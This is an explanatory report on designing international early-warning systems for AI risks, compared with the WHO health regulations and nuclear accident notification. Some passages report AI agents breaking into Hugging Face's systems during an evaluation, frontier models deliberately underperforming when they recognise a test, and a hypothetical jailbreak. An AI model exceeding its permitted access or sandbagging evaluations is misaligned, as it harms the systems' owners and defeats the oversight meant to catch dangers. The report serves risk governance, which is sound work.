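# International alert systems for emerging AI risks: who raises the alarm, how alerts are checked and shared, and lessons from public health and nuclear safety

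## What an alert system for AI risks has to do

An international alert system for AI risks lets people who find evidence of a serious danger from an AI system quickly warn the governments and companies able to act on it, including those in other countries. Public health and nuclear safety have had such systems for decades, but there is no worldwide one for AI. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, several governments and AI companies committed themselves to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", according to the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the US Treasury Secretary still described it as a plan in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Neither agreement settles who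 would send a warning, what would oblige anyone to send it, who would check it or what the recipients would do.

### The chain of an alert

An alert is an urgent message that a serious AI risk has appeared or may soon appear. An alert system has to carry out six steps. Someone detects the danger and reports it, then others sort the report (triage), check it (verification), pass it on (distribution) and act on it (response). Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, divides much the same work among three roles: finders who discover a risk, a coordinator who sorts and routes their reports, and defenders who act on them.

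An invented case shows what each step is for. A developer in one country has released a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A cloud company runs the model for customers from data centres in a second country. A tester at the developer finds that phrasing requests in a certain way gets past the model's safeguards. The model will then write working attacks on software that many utilities in a third country use to control water pumps.

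The tester found this only because pump software was on that day's list. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led effort to build advanced AI, assumes that technical teams working directly with the models will be the first to know of new dangers, but that is true only of dangers they look for. Had the developer left pump software off the list, the first sign would have been a failing pump abroad, and the engineers there would have had no reason to suspect an AI model.

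An alert system has to get findings about AI risks out of the company that makes them. If a tester's manager files a finding for next month's safety review, nobody outside is warned. The tester has to know whom to call, and someone has to answer, even at night. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named contact points at both the company and a government agency, with emergency phone lines open around the clock, like those for reporting incidents to the US nuclear regulator.

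The agency receives the report along with hundreds of others, most of them about rude chatbots and wrong answers. It first sorts them by credibility, severity and urgency, a step called triage. Mehta proposes that the coordinator consider how far the damage could spread, whether the report describes a confirmed compromise or only a possible one, and whether other laboratories have reported similar signs. If officials instead read reports in order of arrival, they may not open this one for days.

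Someone other than the tester then has to repeat the result. If the agency passes on the claim unchecked and it turns out to be wrong, the utilities will have shut down pumps over a false alarm and will take the next alert less seriously. But if the agency waits for complete proof, attackers may strike before it warns the utilities.

Once an alert has been checked, it must reach people who can act on it. The cloud company can block the requests, and the utilities can take their pump controls offline. Other developers also need the alert because, as Mehta points out, a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) may work on similar systems at other laboratories before any one laboratory can respond through internal review. Telling only domestic companies would leave the third country without a warning, but an agency can't tell everybody without publishing the technique.

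Suppose, finally, that the warning reaches a ministry in the third country within the hour, but the duty officer has no authority over water utilities and does not know who does. The officer understands the alert, but the pumps stay online. Mehta treats this gap between discovering a risk and acting on it as one of the two main weaknesses of frontier AI governance. Past emergencies suggest that the concern is justified. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites work by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID, in all of which response networks formed only after the crisis had begun. The paper recommends naming a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis, which would take few resources.

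An alert has to pass every step, so a system can be unreliable even if each step is moderately reliable. If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 53 alerts in a hundred would get through (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). In practice the steps are not independent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of criteria for passing incidents up to international level to ten cases, and found that early gaps carry through to later stages. Missing data and missing definitions both weaken the trigger, the condition that obliges or entitles a reporter to raise an alert. If nobody has defined a type of harm, nobody can score its severity, so it can never meet a threshold based on severity.

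So far, more countries have arrangements for spotting AI risks than for reporting incidents, responding to them or coordinating with other countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring risk signals, but only around a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Around 40% had them for incident response, and fewer than 30% for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The world as a whole is probably less ready than these figures suggest, because more than half of the sample (13 countries) were high-income and publicly documented arrangements may work less well in an emergency than on paper.

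### Incidents, hazards, near misses and precursor signals

People who exchange warnings need to mean the same thing by them. For the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew the main line between actual and potential harm. An AI incident, in their definition, is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

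- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard is the same except that the event *could plausibly lead* to an incident. Perset and Aranda also distinguish degrees of severity. A serious AI incident involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

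A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and Perset and Aranda expressly count near misses as hazards. A precursor signal is evidence of danger before any harm, such as a newly measured capability or a failed safeguard. Such evidence is not always an event in the ordinary sense, but the OECD definition also covers circumstances, and its notes include AI-related risks that could lead to incidents, so a laboratory finding can count as a hazard. In the invented case, the tester's discovery is a precursor signal. An attacker getting into a pump controller would be a near miss if an engineer cut the connection in time, and an incident if the taps ran dry.

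An alert system needs the OECD's hazard category, because a system that waited for incidents would only send alerts after harm had occurred. But the category is far too wide to trigger alerts by itself. Almost any capable model could plausibly contribute to some harm to property or rights, and an office that received an alert about each one would soon stop reading them. The breadth suits the OECD's purpose, which was to keep records consistent across countries while letting each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to cover. The Paris Call uses narrower wording, "serious cyber and AI control incidents and other material precursor signals of serious harm", but does not define "serious" or "material".

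### Databases, evaluations and hotlines

Several existing tools resemble an alert system. One is the incident database, which collects cases after the fact so that people can learn from them. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* presents the organisation's AI Incidents Monitor as a way to see which uses of AI may need regulatory attention and why systems fail. The monitor gathers cases in real time, but it gathers them from public sources, so it would miss the tester's finding, which is not public and should not be until someone has dealt with it. A single report can still serve both learning and warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says the benefits of a reporting system include detecting patterns and quickly getting information to those who need it. Finding patterns can wait until months of data have built up, but the utilities in the invented case have only hours to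 act.

Model evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities and tendencies, is one source of signals. It has been associated with early warning since 2023, when researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes published "Model evaluation for extreme risks". The Decoder reported at the time that Google DeepMind presented the paper as a proposal for an early-warning system. The paper recommends that developers test, starting as early as possible, whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is prone to use them for harm, and that they have policies for reporting the results and responding to them. It also suggests that policymakers set up a formal reporting process, and cautions that evaluation would miss risks that depend on social, political or economic forces outside the model. The proposal covers the detection part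 of the chain well, reporting and response within a company partly, and the links between countries hardly at all.

In 2023, the researchers thought it plausible but uncertain that future AI systems would be able to conduct offensive cyber operations. AI systems can now do this. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA recounts how OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were being evaluated, so the test produced an event that called for a warning. Evaluation tools have also become more sophisticated since 2023, and Mehta notes that EU law now requires evaluations of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Mehta also cites evidence that frontier models sometimes recognise a test and can deliberately underperform in it, so a reassuring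 result is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2023. A worrying result is still very useful, provided that someone is told about it.

A crisis hotline connects governments without their agreeing in advance what they will report. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, likens the planned US-China channel to a nuclear hotline. The official statements it quotes mention the channel in one sentence each and don't list events that would call for its use. A hotline can be useful, for example to explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack. But officials have to decide during an emergency whether to call and how much to say, while members of an alert system make most of those decisions beforehand.

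### Why national reporting is not enough

A government could set up all six steps at home and still miss the danger, because the evidence may be spread across several countries. In the invented case, the developer's country has the test result, the cloud company's country has the records of who has been sending suspicious requests, and the third country has some odd entries in pump logs. Only the test result looks alarming by itself, and under a national reporting law it may reach only a domestic regulator. Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem for developers, who may see their model giving dangerous help but not see the harm, because it happens outside their systems.

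In the Hugging Face break-in, Hugging Face could see an attack, but the evidence that explained it was at OpenAI. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI took several days to realise that the agents were its own. No consequential harm followed. Tracing the agents would probably have taken longer if the two companies had been in different countries whose governments mistrusted each other.

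Cybersecurity teams already exchange warnings across borders, and the signatories of the Paris Call intend to build on cybersecurity arrangements. Those arrangements might be enough for an attack on pump software, but they would be a poor fit for a finding that a model gives real help towards a biological weapon, or for a loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Neither case involves a software flaw to patch, and in the biological case the people who most need the warning work in public health, not network security.

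### The bodies involved

Developers hold most of the early evidence, but they may lose a lot by raising an alarm about their own product. This is one reason to have others examine the models too. An AI security institute, also called an AI safety institute, is a government body that tests advanced models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Canada, France and Singapore are among the other countries with one.

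These institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China is not a member. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after talks in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator.

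The new name describes the work accurately. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members discussed how to test AI agents. Around the same time, they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. None of this work concerns urgent warnings, but it would help an alert system verify findings, since an institute in Tokyo can check a finding from London more easily if both measure in the same way. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says CAISI will use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement science.

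Independent evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. Their findings depend on how much access the developer gives them. Mehta observes that external evaluators, including government institutes, often get more limited access than a company's own testers, and suggests giving their testing hours less weight the more limited their access is. On Mehta's illustrative scale, an hour of testing with full access to a model's internals counts five times as much as an hour through the ordinary customer interface.

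Regulators can compel companies to report only where the law allows it, and legal coverage is patchy. Mehta notes that in the United States, neither CAISI nor the export-control bureau that might receive reports has a mandate to require them.

Most designs also call for a national contact point in each country, an office that sends and receives alerts at any hour, and a clearinghouse, which collects reports, sorts them and passes them to those who need them. The former CISA head wants the US government to run something like a clearinghouse through a weekly council of laboratory experts and security officials, which would send its assessment to a single White House official with the authority to act on it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) preferred a trusted third party outside both government and industry. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety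 Reporting System, which was created because companies were reluctant to share data directly with their regulators.

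## How the world is warned of disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the treaty under which countries warn one another of epidemics and other health dangers that could cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, runs the system. The treaty legally binds 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Governments wrote the current version in 2005, after the previous rules had done almost nothing to reveal an epidemic.

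### The lesson of SARS

By 2002, the old regulations obliged governments to report only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. In November of that year, people in the Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with a new kind of pneumonia, later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which China had no treaty duty to report. On 10 February 2003, ProMED, an email service for disease specialists, published a reader's question about rumours of deaths in the provincial capital. The next day China reported 305 cases and five deaths, almost three months after the first known case.

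By then it was too late to keep the virus in China. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and guests he infected carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers stopped it that summer.

WHO's members adopted the new regulations in May 2005, and the rules took effect in June 2007. Governments must now report any event that may become an international emergency, whatever its cause, so new diseases are no longer excluded. WHO may also act on information from non-government sources, as it did informally with the rumours from Guangdong.

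### From a clinic to Geneva

Every country must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO has its own contact points, and countries confirm their contact details every year. The focal point must also collect information within the country and pass on warnings. In the UK, for example, the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* covers messages between the health department, the UK Health Security Agency, the devolved administrations, the overseas territories and WHO.

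WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current treaty text, including the rules for reporting outbreaks. Local health workers must be able to notice more illness or death than expected for the time and place, and must report it immediately. National officials then have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. If they find that the event may be an international emergency, the country's focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A warning should therefore reach WHO within three days of reaching the capital. The treaty sets no limit in hours on how long a report can take to get from the first patient to the capital, and this stage often takes much longer.

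A first notice to WHO is confidential. WHO uses it to check the event and offer help, but generally may not share it with other countries until one of several conditions is met. For example, WHO may share it after declaring an emergency, confirming that the disease is spreading internationally, or obtaining evidence that the affected country can't contain it. Even then, WHO must consult that country first. A government can therefore report early without immediately alarming its trading partners, but its neighbours may lose days they could have used to prepare.

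WHO can also start the process itself. When it learns of a possible emergency from a newspaper, a doctor or another country, it must ask the government concerned to verify the report. The government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide whatever public health information it has. If the government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. Governments that find imported or exported cases must also report dangers outside their own territory, within 24 hours as far as practicable. For example, Thailand could report an outbreak that its neighbour had missed or hidden.

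WHO has few ways to enforce these rules. It cannot enter a country without permission or fine a government that answers late. Governments that disagree about the rules are supposed to negotiate, and they go to binding arbitration only if they have agreed to it.

### The four questions of Annex 2

National officials decide whether to notify WHO by using a flowchart in Annex 2 of the regulations, a format that proposals for AI alerts have borrowed. It sorts events into three groups. A single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype always requires notice. For a second group, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must work through four questions. They must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. The questions are:

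- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Are other countries likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of the four questions. Annex 2 gives non-binding examples for each question. Cases among health staff or a treatment that has stopped working point to a serious impact, and an event can count as serious even when few or no people have fallen ill. Enquiries from foreign officials or international media count towards a yes on the fourth question, so attention from abroad can help make a local event notifiable.

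The Ebola epidemic that came to light in May 2026 shows how the flowchart is used. Officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) received reports that four health workers had died within four days, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. Response teams investigated in two health zones of the north-eastern province of Ituri. On 15 May, the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, one of the rarer viruses that cause Ebola disease.

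Ebola is in the second group, so officials had to answer the questions. Deaths among health workers made the impact serious. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) describes clusters of unexplained deaths across several health zones, which made the event unusual. Those two answers were enough, and officials could arguably have given both before the laboratory identified the virus. The risk of international spread soon became clear too, when two travellers from the DRC tested positive in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, on 15 and 16 May. Travel restrictions were also likely, since earlier Ebola epidemics had led to them.

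All four answers were therefore yes, but the epidemic had probably begun a couple of months earlier, according to a WHO officer quoted in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* (Anderson, 2026). Ituri was at war, and health workers were among those fleeing. The early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common there. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, the only place in the country that could test for this virus. The usual Ebola test looks for the more common Zaire virus and missed Bundibugyo in the samples, and the negative results delayed the alarm. An AI evaluation can likewise give false reassurance about a danger it does not measure.

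When officials do know of an event, the four questions tend to produce too many notices. Researchers have applied them to past outbreaks of new diseases, using only information available at the time. The questions flagged nearly all the events that experts judged to be of international concern, but also most of the others. That balance would be poor for a public alarm, but it is reasonable for a confidential first notice, which takes little effort to examine and set aside, as long as WHO does not receive too many.

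### ProMED and other informal sources

WHO also searches for outbreaks that no government has reported. Specialists at ProMED, which began in 1994 and is now a programme of the International Society for Infectious Diseases, read reports from doctors, local media and officials, comment on them and send them to subscribers. Other services depend more on software. HealthMap, built at Boston Children's Hospital, searches the web every hour in fifteen languages, and Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network scans news reports. Since 2017, WHO has led Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a platform that combines many such sources so that analysts in different countries can search the same material.

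Laboratory networks are slower than news reports, but their evidence is stronger because they can establish that a virus is new. National influenza centres in more than a hundred countries, for example, collect samples from patients and send selected viruses to specialised laboratories.

Estimates of how often informal sources report outbreaks first vary widely. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) found that non-government sources were the first to make public 39% of 266 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009. It also cites an earlier figure of 65% for outbreaks that WHO recognised. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) found a share of 70% among 111 outbreaks in the second half of 2012.

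Part of the gap comes from which outbreaks the researchers counted. Bahk and colleagues began with 170 outbreaks in official reports and dropped the 59 that they could not find in the informal feeds. If those 59 are counted as outbreaks that governments reported first, the informal share falls to about 46%, fairly close to the earlier study's figure. Some of the "informal" reports also only repeated a government statement. Informal sources probably come first in between two-fifths and half of the outbreaks that officials later confirm, and governments would probably reveal many of the rest without them.

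The size of the lead over official reports is also uncertain. Bahk and colleagues found that official reports came a median of 1.26 days later, and they list earlier studies with lags of 16, 10 and 4 days. They interpret this as a narrowing gap, but the studies measured different things, and the 10-day difference, found by Mondor and colleagues, was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that governments became faster. In Mondor and colleagues' data, the time from the start of an outbreak to a government's first public report fell by about 6% a year.

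Even the faster, non-government sources were slow. They revealed outbreaks a median of 23 days after the start, compared with 33 days for governments. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone outside had heard of the outbreak. Later targets for outbreak response, such as 7-1-7, accordingly set a separate limit for detection.

Neither study measured false alarms, because both started with outbreaks that official sources had reported. A service that published every rumour would have done well in both. Bahk and colleagues found that the early informal report of an outbreak contained the same information as the official one in 61% of cases. When the official report contained more, such as laboratory confirmation, it arrived a median of almost seven days after the informal one. WHO needs both reports, because the informal one lets it start asking questions sooner and the official one can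 add details it needs to understand the outbreak.

### Declaring an emergency

The highest alarm in the 2005 regulations was the public health emergency of international concern. WHO's Director-General can declare one for an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected country but does not need its consent. An Emergency Committee of outside experts gives advice, but the Director-General makes the final decision. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. That country may present its case to the committee but may not delay the meeting to do so.

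A declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations, for example to screen departing travellers or to keep borders open. These expire after three months unless WHO renews them, and governments may ignore them. A government may also adopt stricter measures if they are based on science and restrict travel no more than necessary. If the measures delay people or goods for more than 24 hours, the government must explain them to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider but can't overrule it.

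The time between the first firm news and a declaration has varied from two days to more than four months.

| Epidemic | First firm news | Emergency declared | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009: the United States notifies WHO of a new virus | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014: WHO announces the outbreak in Guinea | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019: WHO picks up a report from Wuhan | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
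| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 15 May 2026: a laboratory identifies the virus | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

### Too loud in 2009, too late in 2014

In April 2009, US laboratories found a new H1N1 influenza virus in two children in California, and Mexican hospitals were already treating severe cases. WHO declared its first emergency under the new rules a week after the US notified it, and in June it declared a pandemic under a separate scale for influenza. The illness proved mild for most people, and rich countries were left with vaccine they did not need. Members of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and journalists reported that some of its advisers had had financial ties to drug companies.

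In 2011, a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret during the pandemic, which had fed suspicion of such influence, and for lacking a proper measure of severity. WHO's influenza scale rose as the virus spread, regardless of how ill it made people. It is also less clear than it seemed at the time that WHO overreacted, because laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths but researchers later estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. WHO had to decide in April, when nobody knew how deadly the virus was.

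Five years later WHO made the opposite mistake. Ebola had been spreading in Guinea since December 2013, and WHO announced the outbreak in March 2014. In June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an emergency only on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

WHO asked an independent panel led by Dame Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, to examine its conduct. The panel's 2015 report called the delay unjustifiable. WHO's staff had warned their superiors, so a lack of information does not explain the delay. The affected governments feared for their economies, and the criticism after 2009 may have made WHO more cautious. The panel also found that almost a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that went beyond WHO's advice. It recommended an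 intermediate level of alert so that WHO could raise concern earlier without declaring a full emergency.

### COVID-19 and Omicron

The informal sources worked well at the start of COVID-19. On 30 December 2019, the health authority in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notice leaked onto social media, and ProMED published a report about it that night, US time. WHO picked up the news on 31 December through its China office and EIOS, and asked China for verification on 1 January. China supplied information on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. WHO informed all governments on 5 January.

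The declaration of an international emergency took much longer. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether the event already qualified. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until 30 January, after a second meeting, to make the declaration. By then there were almost 8,000 confirmed cases, and the virus had reached 18 countries outside China.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting, about a week earlier. It was more critical of what followed. Most governments did little in February, and many acted only after 11 March, when WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force in the regulations. This inaction lost about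 a month, compared with the week at most that an earlier declaration would have saved. The panel proposed that WHO be free to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. A separate committee that reviewed the regulations again called for a way to alert the world to events below the level of an international emergency.

South African scientists found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021, as the regulations ask. The next day, the UK announced a halt to flights from six countries in southern Africa. Within days, the United States, the European Union and many others also imposed travel restrictions, against WHO's advice. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in sequencing viruses. Dutch officials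 soon found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa raised the alarm.

The bans gave every other government a reason to hesitate before reporting the next variant. Any delay caused by such fears is hard to measure. Bahk and colleagues found that official reports of more severe diseases, which are more likely to disrupt trade, were not significantly later than reports of other diseases. But they studied only six months of 2012, and their data could not include outbreaks that governments had managed to conceal.

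### What the 2024 amendments changed

WHO's members agreed on amendments to the regulations on 1 June 2024. The best-known change is a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must already have caused an international emergency and must require rapid and better coordinated action across whole governments and societies. It must also be spreading widely to and within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Because a high risk is enough, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed.

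The new level gives WHO a legal term for what it tried to convey in March 2020 with the word "pandemic". It adds little else, since the main provisions on recommendations, assistance and access to medicines apply to any international emergency. It also ranks above the old alarm, although reviews after Ebola and COVID-19 had recommended adding one below it. Governments rejected a proposal for such a lower alarm, called an "early action alert". WHO can still publish news of smaller outbreaks and share risk assessments, but it has no formal lower alarm to prompt governments to act.

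Some less conspicuous changes deal more directly with early warning. Annex 2 now requires officials to put clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause through the four questions, a description that closely fits Wuhan in December 2019. A government that lacks the information to answer the questions "should" now keep WHO informed, instead of "may". WHO, too, now "should" rather than "may" share information about a serious risk when a government refuses help. Countries must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate the work at home, since a focal point that only passes on messages may have no power over hospitals or borders.

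Governments did not give WHO the powers to publish and investigate that the Independent Panel had wanted. A new committee will oversee how countries carry out the regulations, but the text describes it as "non-adversarial, non-punitive". WHO must also work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines and treatments during an emergency, and a new financial mechanism is meant to help poorer countries pay for surveillance. Both measures offer some benefit to countries that report outbreaks, but they do not compensate anyone for a travel ban.

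Each country had ten months to reject the amendments or enter reservations, and any country that did neither was bound by them. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, contrasts this opt-out system with WHO's separate Pandemic Agreement, which binds only countries that ratify it. An opt-out brings most countries in quickly, but it also lets a government exempt itself from changes it dislikes.

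The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). 9colonne's *WHO, USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* reports that Italy rejected them too. In the same article, the US health secretary and secretary of state argue that the changes threaten the country's right to set its own health policy. South Centre says that a few other countries also rejected the amendments, mainly on grounds of sovereignty, and calls this misguided. The text gives the objection little support, since it affirms the sovereign right of states to make their own health laws and WHO's recommendations remain non-binding.

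The amended regulations came into force on 19 September 2025, and by April 2026 they applied to 182 of the 196 countries, according to WHO. The other 14 had not necessarily all rejected them, because the amendments were not due to take effect until September 2026 in four countries that had refused an earlier set.

### The system in 2026

WHO applied the amended rules to the Ebola epidemic in the DRC. On 17 May 2026, two days after the laboratory result, Tedros declared an international emergency but found that the event was not a pandemic emergency. Anderson reported that this was the first time a Director-General had made a declaration before convening the Emergency Committee. Tedros relied on a provision for cases in which WHO and the affected countries agree that there is an emergency, and the DRC and Uganda did not object. The committee met two days later and supported both decisions.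 Waiting for the committee had caused a week's delay in January 2020, so declaring first was an improvement.

WHO advised every country to keep its borders open, saying that closures push travellers onto unwatched crossings and hinder the response. Within days the United States, which had already left WHO, barred citizens of the DRC, Uganda and Sudan from entering. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said WHO had been "a little late" to identify the outbreak. Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' surveillance and does not replace it. The world did learn of the epidemic late, but the regulations leave detection to national governments, and the DRC's government could barely operate in Ituri.

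The disease kept spreading despite the rapid declaration. By 17 November, the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and only the West African epidemic of 2014 had been larger. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases. There was no licensed vaccine when the epidemic began, and fighting kept response teams out of some areas. Of the 720 deaths in the DRC in the three weeks before that count, 452 happened outside treatment centres, which suggests that health workers were still finding many patients too late. On 18 November, Tedros extended the emergency on the committee's advice. Nine days later, WHO (2026) issued new recommendations, calling for better security and faster research.

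## How states warn each other of nuclear accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that works with the United Nations, runs the system through which countries warn each other of nuclear accidents. The system's rules are shorter than the International Health Regulations and leave more to the judgement of the country where the accident happens. But neighbouring countries can still check on a government that stays silent, because radioactive material drifts across borders and instruments can identify it.

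### Three hours in Sweden

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, employees leaving Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant crossed open ground and set off the radiation monitors at the gate. Staff found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings. Forsmark still looked like the probable source, and about 600 workers left the plant, according to a contemporary broadcast quoted in RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*.

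The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records that the institute heard about Forsmark at around 10 a.m. and soon learned of high readings at a research centre 200 kilometres away, then in Finland and Denmark. At 12.15, Sweden's defence research institute, which ran sensitive air samplers to detect nuclear weapons tests, became involved. Its staff analysed the latest filter from Stockholm, and the ratios between the radioactive substances showed that they came from a reactor accident. An automatic calculation traced Stockholm's air that morning back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish reactor. By about 1 p.m. the researchers had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

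Instruments could not show which reactor had exploded or what state it was in, and only the Soviet government could provide that information. Suspicion first fell on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is, according to Jensen and Lindhe in *Monitoring the fallout*. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. That evening the government issued a four-sentence statement that gave neither the date of the accident nor its seriousness, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* (2011).

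Sweden could have known sooner. It had 25 stations that continuously recorded radiation from the ground, and some of them registered a rise on 27 April. Nobody raised the alarm until the gate monitors sounded the next day.

### The Early Notification Convention

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The negotiations took only four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The negotiators could draw on guidelines for reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped to draft. When asked what the new treaty would have changed, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". The convention came into force a month later and now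 has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), obliges a country to give notice when an accident meets all of these conditions:

- it involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel or waste plant, the transport of nuclear fuel, or the use of radioactive materials in medicine and industry;
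- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape;
- the material has crossed an international border or may do so;
- the release could matter for radiological safety in another country.

The convention sets no number for the last condition. The country that had the accident decides whether its neighbours have reason to worry.

If the conditions are met, the country must notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected "forthwith", giving the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then promptly send details that help other countries protect their people. These include the probable cause, the amount and composition of the release, the height it reached, the weather, local radiation readings, and any evacuation or other protective measures. The country must send the information it has at the time, even if it is incomplete, and add to it later. The IAEA forwards the first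 notice to all its members and parties, and supplies the details on request.

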